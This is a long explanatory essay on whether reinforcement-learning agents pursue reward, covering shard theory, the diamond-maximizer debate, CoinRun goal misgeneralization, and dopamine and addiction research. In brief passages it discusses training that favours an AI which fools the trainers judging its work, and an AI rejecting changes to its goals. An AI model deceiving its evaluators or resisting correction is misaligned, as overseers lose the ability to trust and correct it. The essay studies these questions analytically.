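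The reply gives the example of Dreamer, a method that learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. Its developers wanted a general way to produce high-scoring policies, while an earlier experiment only needed policies good enough to study. The reply therefore predicts that an agent trained with Dreamer to find cheese in a maze would look more like a reward maximizer than the agents in that experiment.

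Defenders of Turner answer that people have long predicted more dangerous algorithms, yet the core of the most successful methods has changed little in three decades. PPO, for example, is a modified version of REINFORCE. This is a reasonable point about the record so far, but it doesn't remove the incentive. An argument that relies on the limits of today's exploration and credit assignment weakens as researchers overcome those limits.

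### Neither reward nor diamonds

Even if Turner is right that an agent won't pursue reward, it might not pursue what its designers wanted either. He tried to show how designers could succeed. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how fairly simple techniques might produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are much easier to define than a good future. The plan counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone or makes fewer diamonds than it could, as long as it ends up making real diamonds rather than some odd substitute.

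Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had posed the diamond problem, objected in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He thinks training on diamonds alone would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards them. To make it intelligent, the designers would have to add tasks that require thought, and the rewards for those tasks would promote other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI might also learn a slightly different goal from the intended one, such as wanting glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds.

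Soares expects these flaws to become much worse once the AI is smart enough to reflect on its own goals, because the outcome depends on how it settles conflicts between those goals. He compares this to people who could never kill a hundred thousand others one at a time but could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, such a person might decide to care more about distant strangers, or to care less about people nearby. The feeling that starts out stronger doesn't always prevail, so a strong interest in diamonds might not survive reflection either.

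In his replies, Turner asks why the AI would want glittering things "rather than" diamonds and not "in addition to" them. He agrees that it's hard to get the interest in diamonds to form properly, and calls this one of the main ways his plan could fail, but he thinks relatively simple measures might solve it. If an interest in diamonds did form, the reasoning about the button would apply, and the AI would have a reason to reject changes that led to a future without diamonds. But the interest would need enough influence when the AI weighs its goals, and Soares doubts that it would have it.

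Turner and Soares were also trying to solve different problems. Soares says the original challenge was to build an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, in order to learn how to aim a mind at a target. An AI that makes some diamonds and spends most of its resources on other things would satisfy Turner but not Soares.

John Wentworth's objection bears more directly on the dispute about reward. The plan assumes that the AI's trainers always identify diamonds correctly. Suppose they mistake good glass for diamond in 3% of cases. An AI that seeks diamonds loses reward in those cases, while one that seeks whatever its trainers would call a diamond does not. Wentworth expects training to favour the second AI. That AI wouldn't need to understand its trainers fully, since learning any simple pattern in their mistakes would be enough.

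This is the selection argument again, applied to a goal that lies between the task and the reward. An AI that wants its trainers to say "diamond" doesn't want the number in the computer, so it isn't a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. But it would still have good reason to fool the people who judge its work, a problem Turner did not mean his essay on reward to cover.

A 2022 experiment shows that a trained agent can pursue neither reward nor the goal its designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned reward only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, though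 it could still avoid monsters and jump over gaps.

This agent didn't pursue the reward function's target, which supports Turner against anyone who thinks that reward determines an agent's goal by definition. It didn't pursue the coin either, which supports Soares. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent that understood both reward and its task would choose reward, because a network that sees only the screen of a simple game can't learn about its own training. The researchers also found that the agent missed the coin much less often when even a small share of the training levels had the coin elsewhere. This somewhat supports Turner's hope for simple remedies, at least where designers know which two things to separate.

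## How reinforced thoughts could give people values about the world

The agent in CoinRun came to pursue the end of the level because running there had always earned reward. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Pope and Turner propose that people acquire their values in a similar way, except that people have much richer thoughts for reward to strengthen. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety, introduced the theory as a way of looking for similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

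In shard theory, a shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, uses friendship as an example. Seeing a friend smile triggers reward in a person's brain. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After many such occasions, the person has a lasting tendency to seek out friends.

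Pope and Turner call such tendencies values, though one reader pointed out that philosophers would call them desires. In Pope and Turner's sense, someone who believes that charity is good but never acts on the belief doesn't value charity.

### Three assumptions about the brain

The account assumes three things:

1. Most of the cortex starts without specific content. The cortex is the brain's outer layer, which does much of the work of perceiving, speaking and planning. Genes may fix its large-scale layout, but its local connections start out mostly random, like the parameters of an untrained network.
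2. The brain learns a world model by prediction. It constantly guesses what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong, much as a language model does in pretraining. This doesn't require reward.
3. Hardwired circuits beneath the cortex supply reward, for example when sugar reaches the tongue, and reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it.

The overview *Shard Theory* treats the cortex as a trained agent that gets its observations from the outside world and its reward from deeper brain circuits. On this view, to explain someone's values, we would ask how those values would have differed if the person had had different experiences, or circuits that rewarded different things.

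Reward can strengthen a thought about juice only if the learner can already think about juice or something close to it. A baby acquires concepts of objects and people by predicting what it will see and feel, and reward can then build on those concepts.

### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of juice in front of it. At first the baby has little more than reflexes, such as closing its hand on whatever touches its palm and putting things in its mouth. It waves its arms, happens to catch the pouch, and gets some juice. The sugar sets off reward, which strengthens whatever led the baby to move its hand towards the pouch. The baby is then more likely to reach for a pouch the next time it sees one.

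So far this habit depends on seeing the pouch, so it does nothing when the pouch is behind the baby. But as the baby's world model improves, the baby learns that things still exist when they are out of sight. One day it turns around while the pouch is behind it, finds the juice and drinks. Drinking the juice strengthens turning around when the baby's world model places juice behind it. Later the child learns to crawl to the kitchen where the juice was yesterday, and later still to ask for some.

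Pope and Turner call this collection of influences the juice shard. They group the influences because similar rewards produced them all. The early ones are fixed responses to a sight, while the later ones depend on where the child believes the juice is, so the child can find juice in places where it has never found any.

They don't mean that the shard is a value estimate, or prediction of reward. One of them, discussing a person's liking for cake, explained that past rewards had only made the person more likely to eat cake on seeing it. A reader inferred that someone who had surgery that made cake taste bad would still feel drawn to it, despite knowing it would be unpleasant, until enough disappointing bites had weakened the shard.

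### How shards compete

A child may want juice from the kitchen and its mother's company in the garden, but can't be in both places at once. Pope and Turner describe the choice as a kind of bidding. An active juice shard raises the probability of plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice, and may lower the probability of plans that don't. Other shards do the same for their own objects. The bidding is a metaphor, and Turner has said he doesn't picture little people in the head. He guesses that even complicated shards share one world model.

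Suppose the juice shard adds 2 to the score of going to the kitchen when a pouch is in view and 0.5 when it isn't, while the wish for company always adds 1 to the score of going to the garden. If we turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax, as we did for the cleaning robot, the child goes to the kitchen 73% of the time with the pouch in view and 38% of the time without it. The child has the same learned influences in both cases, but the situation changes how active they are.

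Pope and Turner explain several familiar inconsistencies this way. Turner says he is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them. On this account, people care more about a child drowning in front of them than about distant strangers because most of their rewards for helping others came from helping face to face. Someone who wants to eat less sugar may avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket because one shard steers them away from a situation that would activate another.

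Such explanations are easy to produce, and one reader found them strange because they seem to leave out people's general ability to think. An adult who understands what drowning is might not need any particular history of making children smile to want to save a drowning child. The reader also worried that the theory could explain anything. Pope and Turner had said it rules out, for example, a person becoming timid around sunflowers when nothing in their past connected the two. The reader replied that past rewards connected with nature in general might explain the timidity.

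The worry seems justified, since we rarely know anyone's history of rewards in enough detail to check such an explanation. A defender of the theory said the best way to refute it would be to disprove its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning. The assumptions may also be incomplete. A defender accepted that a new mother's care for her young, which follows hormonal changes rather than a history of reward, counts against a version that includes only prediction and reinforcement.

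### What a reinforced thought is about

When the baby drinks, it may have several thoughts at once, which we could put into words as "there is juice", "I taste sweetness" and "this feels good". All of them are active when the reward arrives. If reward strengthens whatever thoughts were active, it isn't obvious why the baby would come to value juice rather than the taste or the feeling.

Timing is part of the answer, because reward strengthens the link between a thought and a decision only if the thought is present when the learner decides. When the baby first reaches for the pouch, it sees the juice but doesn't yet taste anything. With the update and numbers from the grabbing robot, the influence of seeing juice on reaching rises by 0.25, while the influences of sweetness and of feeling good stay at 0 because neither is active yet. Sweetness is present when the baby decides whether to keep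 sucking, so it gains influence over sucking instead.

This works for a baby that only reacts to what it sees. An older child can imagine the juice, the sweetness and the good feeling before it reaches for the pouch, so all three thoughts are present when it decides. For this case, Pope and Turner's account must add that the child makes its decisions in terms of its world model. To get the juice, it has to represent where the pouch is and what is in the way, and the thought "this will feel good" doesn't include that information. If only the thoughts that guided the action get credit, most of the credit goes to thoughts about juice.

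However, credit assignment is rarely that exact. An idle thought about feeling good could gain influence just by being present, as the blue wall did in the robot's room.

Further experience can make this worse. Suppose the child has imagined juice, sweetness and feeling good before reaching for juice, and each thought has gained an influence of 0.25. When the child then sees a lollipop, it imagines sweetness and feeling good, but not juice, and reaches with a probability of 0.62. If it gets the lollipop and a reward of 1, the influences of sweetness and feeling good rise to about 0.44, while that of juice stays at 0.25. Varied experience favours sweetness over juice because sweetness accompanies every sugary reward. The thought of feeling good might gain even more influence, because it can accompany rewards of every kind. Turner noticed this problem in agents trained on many tasks.

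The account therefore doesn't establish that a child will value juice itself. It more plausibly predicts that the child will want juice, sweet things in general and, to some extent, pleasure. That is roughly what we find in children, and Turner accepts that pleasure partly motivates most people.

### The parent who would rather not be deceived

In a harder test, a mother must choose between two outcomes. In one, her child is safe, but she will believe for the rest of her life that the child is dead. In the other, the child is dead, but she will always believe that the child is safe. Many parents would choose the first, although the second would feel far better. This choice would be hard to explain if people valued only their own experiences.

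Pope and Turner's account can explain it. The mother has spent years making decisions about her child, such as holding the child's hand near a road or calling a doctor. While making them, she thought mostly about the child, the road and the fever, and rarely about her own beliefs. Reward strengthened the influence of those thoughts. She now judges the two outcomes by what she currently believes would happen in each. Her world model represents the second outcome as one in which her child is dead and she is mistaken, so the influences built up over years of care count against it. She would later feel content in that outcome, but this doesn't change her judgment, because she is deciding with her current beliefs rather than her future ones.

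The prediction assumption helps explain why the mother's thoughts were about the child. A child who persists from one moment to the next is a good explanation of what she sees and hears, so a brain that learns to predict will represent the child. Thoughts about one's own beliefs are less useful for looking after a toddler, and people probably have them less often.

But the mother gets the same reward whether her child is safe or she falsely believes it is. The circuits that issue reward respond to what reaches the brain, and a convincing deception produces the same signals there as the truth. Her rewards therefore never favoured caring about the child over caring about the belief that the child is safe. At most, thoughts about the child were more common to begin with, and as in the calculation with the three thoughts, a common thought stays more common than a rare one when both earn the same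 reward.

Seeking reassurance and seeking safety may not always be rewarded equally. Reassurance brings relief whether or not it is true, and it can be easier to get than safety. Someone who puts off a medical test for fear of the result and a parent who prefers not to ask what a teenager does at night both seem to be protecting a belief. The account allows for such people too. It explains how reward could produce a mother who cares about her child's actual safety, but not how often it will.

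### Why genes cannot point to learned concepts

Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) argues that genes can't directly build the fear of death or the love of family into the brain. If they could, people wouldn't need reinforcement to acquire these values.

Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of trees during training, but the engineer can't write a program in advance that finds this concept in the network, because nobody knows which parts will encode it. Similarly, if the cortex starts out mostly random, the concept of death will form in different neurons in different people, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Turner says the same of circuits that would detect thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or tampering with one's own reward.

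Genes can specify a circuit that responds to the senses, because the nerves from the eyes and tongue enter the brain at predictable places. Turner's example is an inborn detector for cute faces that takes its input from the retina and triggers reward. He concludes that genes supply fairly simple machinery and that learning builds values about death, family or status on top of it.

A circuit could find the concept of a person by its position if learned concepts formed in predictable places relative to one another. Turner argues against this using people blind from birth. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so such a circuit would be connected to the wrong place, yet they care about others. This is good evidence against a circuit that relies on position alone, but Turner admits that it doesn't rule out other methods. One reader suggested that genes might encode something like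 a few compressed pictures of trees, so that the brain could look for whichever neuron responds to them most strongly.

Turner put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, and raised it to 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He lowered it to 3% after reading about a dispute over pecking in chicks. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz regarded pecking as innate, but Daniel Lehrman cited research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman argued that calling a behaviour innate tends to stop people from asking how it develops.

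These estimates seem too confident, because the argument concerns only one way genes could shape values. It shows that genes probably can't specify a particular neuron and attach fear to it. It provides little evidence about how complex the inborn circuits for responding to the senses and the body are, or how reliably they lead learning to the same result.

### The objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks that studies of twins and adopted children contradict the account. Miller (2022), in *The heritability of human values*, calls it a "relatively Blank Slate" theory, meaning one that leaves too much of human nature to experience. His evidence is heritability, which is a ratio:

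heritability = variation that goes with genetic differences ÷ total variation

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences explain, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits, based on more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49. He reports mild to moderate heritability for a wide range of traits related to values, including political, religious and moral ones. The family people grew up in typically made little difference.

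Turner had already answered a similar point from a reader who mentioned political attitudes. Mathematical skill also seems to be heritable, he said, but evolution had little reason to build a circuit for mathematics. Genes might instead affect the brain regions that people use for mathematics, by changing how well those regions learn or how their neurons first connect. He expected similar explanations for inherited biases. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Pope said he hadn't studied behaviour genetics much, but guessed roughly that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He described shard theory as a claim about the mechanisms through which genes can act.

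The juice example shows why we can't tell from heritability alone whether a value is learned or specified by genes. Suppose every child in a town gets the same juice, and the children differ only in how strongly sugar sets off reward, which depends entirely on their genes. Children with stronger reward will form stronger juice shards. The heritability of wanting juice would then be 1, although every child learned to want it and no gene refers to juice.

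Miller also argues that if genes only set up a simple reward system at birth, they should explain less of the difference between people as people gain experience. Studies often find the opposite. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and the heritability of helpful behaviour also rises between the ages of 2 and 7.

Byrnes, who thinks the shard theory essays drew on his work, wasn't surprised by this. He imagines Alice, whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who never encounters them in her sheltered childhood. As an adult, she reads more and meets more people, so she comes across these ideas and finds they suit her. Her genes therefore have more effect on her politics at 40 than at 10. Byrnes adds that inborn rewards themselves change with age, as sexual desire does at puberty.

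Miller also points to brain-imaging studies that find genetic effects on structure and wiring throughout the cortex, which he thinks contradicts the assumption that the cortex starts out random. But the assumption is about local connections. Byrnes compares the young cortex to an image-recognition network before training. Its designers have already decided which layers connect and that neighbouring pixels belong together, but the network hasn't yet learned to recognise anything. Turner said the assumption isn't essential to his account of how reward builds values. If it were false, though, he would wonder what else evolution had built in, and would rely less on the account.

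The weak effect of family seems a bigger problem for Pope and Turner's view than heritability does. If values come from a person's history of rewards, we would expect a shared home to make siblings more alike, since parents control much of what happens to a young child. Byrnes's story about Alice could resolve this, because people with similar inborn rewards may reach similar values by different paths. But that explanation relies heavily on inborn rewards. Pope and Turner call these rewards "crude", a word Byrnes wouldn't use. He guesses that describing the reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants.

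### Old ideas and missing ones

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, wrote critical reviews of both essays. He thinks most of the claims in *The shard theory of human values* are at least approximately true, but that almost none of the true ones are new. Most had already appeared in research on active inference and in theories that describe the mind as many interacting agents. He considers the new claims mostly confused, and gives the argument about the genome as an example. He also complains that the new vocabulary makes it harder for alignment researchers to find the older work.

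Active inference is the theory that the brain predicts what it will sense and then acts to make its predictions come true. For example, a person whose brain predicts a normal body temperature registers cold as an error and puts on a coat. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit says the theory is hard to explain even in two hours and that many of the original papers present it horribly. This may be one reason people outside the field keep rediscovering its ideas.

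The bidding also has precedents. Neuroscientists describe a similar competition in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, in which brain regions each promote one behaviour, such as fleeing or mating, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest signal through. The economist Douglas Bernheim argues that people often work out what they prefer only when they have to choose, so the situation affects which preference they arrive at. Pope and Turner reply that they propose where such preferences come from, which Bernheim's theory leaves open. That fairly answers the comparison with Bernheim, but much of Kulveit's complaint about originality still seems right.

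Kulveit's objection to the genome argument is more important. Long before the cortex evolved, animals had circuits that regulated temperature, blood sugar and hormones. He argues that the newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting signals from inside the body, so the concepts they form are connected to these older circuits from the start. If so, the genome doesn't have to locate a concept after it has formed. As evidence, he points out that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers the bodily reactions of fear.

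Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this possibility, but asked what evidence shows that genes can reach abstract concepts in this way. The example of the armed stranger doesn't show it, because experience could also have connected the concept with fear. Still, Turner's argument doesn't rule out the mechanism Kulveit described.

*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* (2024), a review of the psychology and neuroscience of learning, agrees that the emphasis on context resembles known kinds of learning, such as conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect a signal or an action with what follows. But it finds a different gap in shard theory, which doesn't address top-down influences. These may make the learning of values less local. For example, someone might read about factory farms, decide that eating meat is wrong, and soon feel differently about dozens of dishes that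 have always tasted good. The general conclusion would have changed all these likings at once, without separate reinforcement for each dish.

One commenter on the review thought shard theory was correct for very basic reinforcement learners, but wondered whether larger systems that run for longer might develop higher-level goals. Pope and Turner had said their essay was meant to cover the simple case, and that people's answers to abstract questions about what is good depend heavily on the simpler values they formed earlier. The new vegetarian may well have cared about animals since childhood, and reward may have built that concern. But the account would also have to explain how this concern, together with an argument, can override thirty years of being rewarded for eating meat.

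## What experiments on animals and people show

Pope and Turner's account of human values depends on the claim that a signal in the brain strengthens the activity that led to it. Experimenters can test this claim in animals. The best-studied candidate for the signal is dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release in short bursts.

### What dopamine neurons respond to

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a little fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice,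 the neurons fired below their usual rate when the juice should have come.

These neurons therefore do not simply report juice. Schultz and colleagues interpret their firing as a reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV′ − V

Here r is the current reward, V is the value estimate (the forecast of future reward) from the moment before, V′ is the new estimate, and γ is the discount factor. The maze robot with a table of value estimates uses the same quantity when it corrects its estimate for one square based on the next.

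Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Before training, the monkey's forecast is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light raises the forecast from 0 to 1, so the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives as expected, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If it fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which matches the dip.

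This helps Pope and Turner's account in one way, because the signal can arrive long before the juice. The burst at the light can strengthen anything the monkey does that makes the light come on. A person could similarly learn to value steps that lead to a meal or a meeting with friends, even if these come much later.

Learning from prediction errors also makes credit assignment less crude. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the light is then paired with a sound before the food arrives, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. The rat already fully expected the food, so there was no error to learn from. In the example of the grabbing robot, the blue wall got as much credit as the trash because the robot expected nothing from either. If the robot had already learned to expect reward from trash, a wall that appeared later would have gained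 no credit. An idle thought such as "this will feel good" would also be blocked if it came after the child had learned what to expect from juice. But blocking favors whatever the learner connected with reward first, which could be the thought about feeling good.

A brain that computes this error must contain a forecast of reward, and Schultz and colleagues consider models in which dopamine influences choices directly as well as driving learning. The finding is less helpful to Turner's argument in this respect, because the argument works less well for a learner that ranks its options by expected reward, as we saw with agents that plan.

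### Rewarding a pattern of brain activity

Recordings can't show that dopamine causes learning, since dopamine might only accompany it. Researchers can test for causation with optogenetics, giving neurons a protein that makes them fire in response to light. A natural reward that is better than expected raises the firing of dopamine neurons for only about 200 milliseconds. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, imitated this brief increase in mice with light pulses and found that the pulses were enough to reinforce an action.

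*Evidence for a neural law of effect* (Athalye, Santos and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment closest to Turner's claim, in which mice were rewarded for brain activity rather than for actions. The researchers recorded neurons in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement, and arbitrarily picked two groups of two to four neurons. One target pattern required the first group to become more active while the second became less active, and the other required the reverse. Before training, both patterns were rare and occurred equally often. Every half second, a computer turned the difference in activity between the groups into one of seven tones, so the mouse could hear how close it was to either target. Only one of the targets triggered a two-second burst of stimulation in the dopamine neurons.

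Ten mice had the light-sensitive protein, and six control mice received the same light without it. Over four daily sessions, the mice with the protein produced the rewarded pattern more and more often, while the controls did not. The neurons that made up the pattern also began to vary together as the target required, but other neurons recorded nearby did not, so the pattern was not simply a habit the mice already had. Athalye and colleagues think the mice gradually built up this coordination from neurons that had mostly varied independently, which agrees with Turner's later correction that reward can create computations as well as strengthen them.

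This is good evidence that a reward signal can strengthen specific brain activity that precedes it. The effect doesn't depend on visible movement, since the researchers found none that the stimulation had reinforced, although they could not rule out very subtle ones. But only five of the ten mice came to prefer the rewarded pattern to its opposite in both of the last two sessions. A mouse could also have learned to aim for a low tone, which would make the pattern a means of getting something it could hear. And a pattern in four to eight neurons of the motor cortex is much simpler than a thought like "the pizza shop is nearby". Nobody has shown that dopamine strengthens a thought of that kind in the same way.

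### How far back the credit goes

The overview of shard theory includes a guess that a baby's brain might strengthen everything that started within the last 30 seconds. Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, measured something similar in mice. A wireless sensor tracked each mouse as it moved freely around a box, and a program sorted its movements into about 35 kinds. The researchers chose one kind of movement for each mouse and stimulated the mouse's dopamine neurons for 0.6 seconds whenever it made that movement.

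In the 15 mice whose neurons responded to the light, the chosen movement became noticeably more common after only 10 to 15 stimulations, but it didn't in 10 control mice. At first, other movements also became more common if they resembled the chosen one or tended to come shortly before it, while movements very unlike it became rarer. With more stimulation, the mice narrowed their behaviour down to the chosen movement.

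Stimulation strengthened transitions between movements that usually happened during it or within 1.2 seconds before it, but not those that usually happened afterwards. Tang and colleagues describe the effect's overall reach as a few seconds. This supports the claim that reward strengthens earlier behaviour, including behaviour that did not help produce it, but the window is much shorter than the one imagined in the overview.

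The researchers then required the mice to make two movements in a fixed order, with any amount of time and other activity in between. Fourteen of the 15 mice eventually learned the sequence. Mice that naturally left a long gap between the two movements learned more slowly, and tended to improve suddenly once the gap had shrunk to less than about two to four seconds. The mice first refined the movement nearest the stimulation and only later the one before it. A longer chain of behaviour could grow backwards from a reward in the same way. The results also suggest that a burst of dopamine can't directly strengthen a decision made last week. To explain the parent's care for a child over many years, the account needs either frequent small rewards or forecasts that supply a signal along the way.

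The learned behaviour was also easy to undo. When the stimulation stopped, the mice made the chosen movement less often, though they still tried it in bursts. When the researchers started rewarding a different movement, the old one fell back to its original frequency. Pope and Turner are trying to explain values that last for years and sometimes resist new incentives. The mice showed no such persistence, but a few days of stimulation in an empty box is very different from a childhood.

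Another experiment fits the account badly. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, a 2024 study, used a task in which a mouse's choice leads to one of two places, and the better place changes from time to time. A reward in this task affects what the mouse chooses next. In seven mice with light-sensitive dopamine neurons, stimulating those neurons did not have the same effect, even though the mice poked their noses into a port to get the same stimulation in a different setting. The study's explanation is that the mouse seems to treat a reward as evidence about which place is currently better.

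Gwern's network with two levers worked like this, switching levers after a run of failures without any change to its parameters. Reinforcement might have taught the mice to make such inferences during training, as it did the network. But once the mice had learned the task, a reward changed their choices mainly by giving them information. An account in which each reward simply strengthens whatever came before it would leave out this effect.

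### Food or habit

A rat may press a lever because it wants sugar and has learned that pressing produces it. Psychologists call this behavior goal-directed. Alternatively, past rewards may have tied pressing to the sight of the lever, so that the rat presses without regard to what will follow. This is a habit in the strict sense, and it is what Thorndike's law describes.

A rat that presses a lever only because pressing was rewarded and a rat that presses to get the food behave the same way until the food loses its value. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of whether they pressed. They then made some rats averse to the lever's food and the others averse to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and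 then injecting it with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, they let the rats press the lever without delivering any food. The rats averse to the lever's food pressed less than the others.

The rats must have connected pressing with that particular food, and pressed less because they no longer wanted it. Illness alone can't explain the difference, since both groups had acquired an aversion. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty, because the lever produced no food. This procedure is called outcome devaluation.

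The result counts against the view that reward only strengthens a link between a sight and a movement. It fits the later stages of Pope and Turner's story about juice, in which the child uses its knowledge of where the juice is. But it doesn't settle whether the rat cares about the food or about the reward the food brings. Once a food makes a rat feel sick, eating it is presumably no longer rewarding, so a rat that pursued reward would stop pressing too.

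Habits do appear with practice. Adams found in 1982 that after much longer training, rats kept pressing the lever even when they had become averse to the food. These rats fit Turner's description of a learner that acts out what reward has strengthened. But the juice example has the opposite order, since the baby begins with fixed responses and only later acts on what it knows. The two don't contradict each other, because an adult rat already knows a good deal about its world before it meets a lever. Still, long reinforcement can make behaviour less sensitive to the outcome it was once for, so it would be a surprising way to come to care about that outcome.

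Later work found that a rat sometimes has to taste a food again after it has been paired with nausea before it stops working for it. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), 16 thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in a row for a sugar solution, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half received the nauseating drug straight after a session with sugar, and the other half received it six hours later, when it had much less effect on how they valued the sugar. The next day, the rats that had received the drug straight away did less of the second action, the one closest to the sugar, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, all the rats got the drug straight away, and half then drank the sugar solution again before the test. Those rats cut back on the first action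 as well.

The person described earlier still feels drawn to cake after surgery makes it taste bad. Before the rats tasted the sugar again, they were much like this person, at least in the action furthest from the sugar. This supports the idea that a learned attraction to something can outlast the reward it used to bring. The evidence isn't decisive, because a rat that forecasts reward might also keep going if its forecast was out of date. Balleine and colleagues also report that Robert Rescorla found reduced pressing without a second taste, and they suggest that his rats' actions were closer to the food.

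People also seem to combine the two ways of choosing. In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, Daw, Dolan and colleagues found that people learn both a world model and preferences that come directly from reinforcement. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, reflected both kinds of learning, in about the proportions that best explained each person's choices. The researchers had expected it to reflect only the simpler kind, which comes directly from reinforcement. A human "reward signal" may therefore already depend on what the person believes about the world, which would make it harder to separate the signal from the thoughts it reinforces.

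### Animals that can press the button

The robot in Turner's argument declines to press its reward button because it cares about trash. Experimenters have put rats in a similar position since 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner published *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds was giving a rat brief electric shocks to the brain as it wandered an open space, and noticed that it kept going back to where it had received the last one. He and his colleagues then let rats work for the stimulation. In one of Olds's boxes, a rat would step on a pedal about 25 times in the first hour when the pedal did nothing, and 200 times or more when each press stimulated its brain.

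Rats often choose this stimulation over food and sex, according to Schultz and colleagues. Optogenetics has since made the experiment more precise. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a 2023 review, describes mice that press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. Some of the mice keep pressing even when each press also gives them a foot shock.

By Turner's definition, a rat that reliably chooses stimulation over food is a reward optimizer, even if it doesn't know what reward is. But this doesn't refute his explanation of how reward works, because he would expect a learner that finds the button before understanding it to end up pressing it. The experiments show that an ordinary animal's existing interest in food and mates offers little protection once something delivers the reward signal directly. They don't show whether an animal that foresaw this would refuse to press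 the button the first time.

People can foresee the effects of stimulating their own brains, at least to some extent. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath let a few patients do this. One young man, whom Heath was trying to make heterosexual, pressed his button up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the researchers took it away. In *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (1986), Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode implanted to relieve chronic pain. She stimulated herself for much of the day and neglected her health and her family. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device away from her, then demanded it back.

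Turner's argument predicts that someone who understands the button and cares about other things would make requests like hers. Her demands to have the device back show that this understanding was not enough to stop her from seeking it. However, she had already used it heavily by then, and we can't conclude much from a few patients whom doctors chose because they were ill.

### Wanting without liking

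Addiction provides far more human evidence than electrodes do. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) argues that the brain has separate systems for wanting something and for liking it, and that dopamine drives the wanting. This differs from the obvious explanation, which is that people take drugs for pleasure, or later to escape withdrawal, and so pursue something inside their own heads.

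Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. In early experiments, researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions of rats' brains. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips as usual when sugar solution was put straight into their mouths. Rats with raised dopamine pursued food more but didn't appear to enjoy it more. Similarly, Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings of how much they like sweet drinks.

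According to this theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people react more and more strongly to things connected with the drug. They want the drug more, even if they like it no more than before, or less. This can last for months or years after they stop using it.

An experiment with cocaine users shows unusually clearly that a drug can reinforce an action without producing any feeling the person notices. The participants could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt nothing from the cocaine and said that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they took to be a placebo, though they would not work for a real placebo.

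This strongly supports the claim that reward can strengthen an act without creating any thought about reward. The participants didn't believe they were getting anything, so they were not trying to get a signal in their brains. It also somewhat supports Turner's doubt that pleasure and the brain's learning signal are the same.

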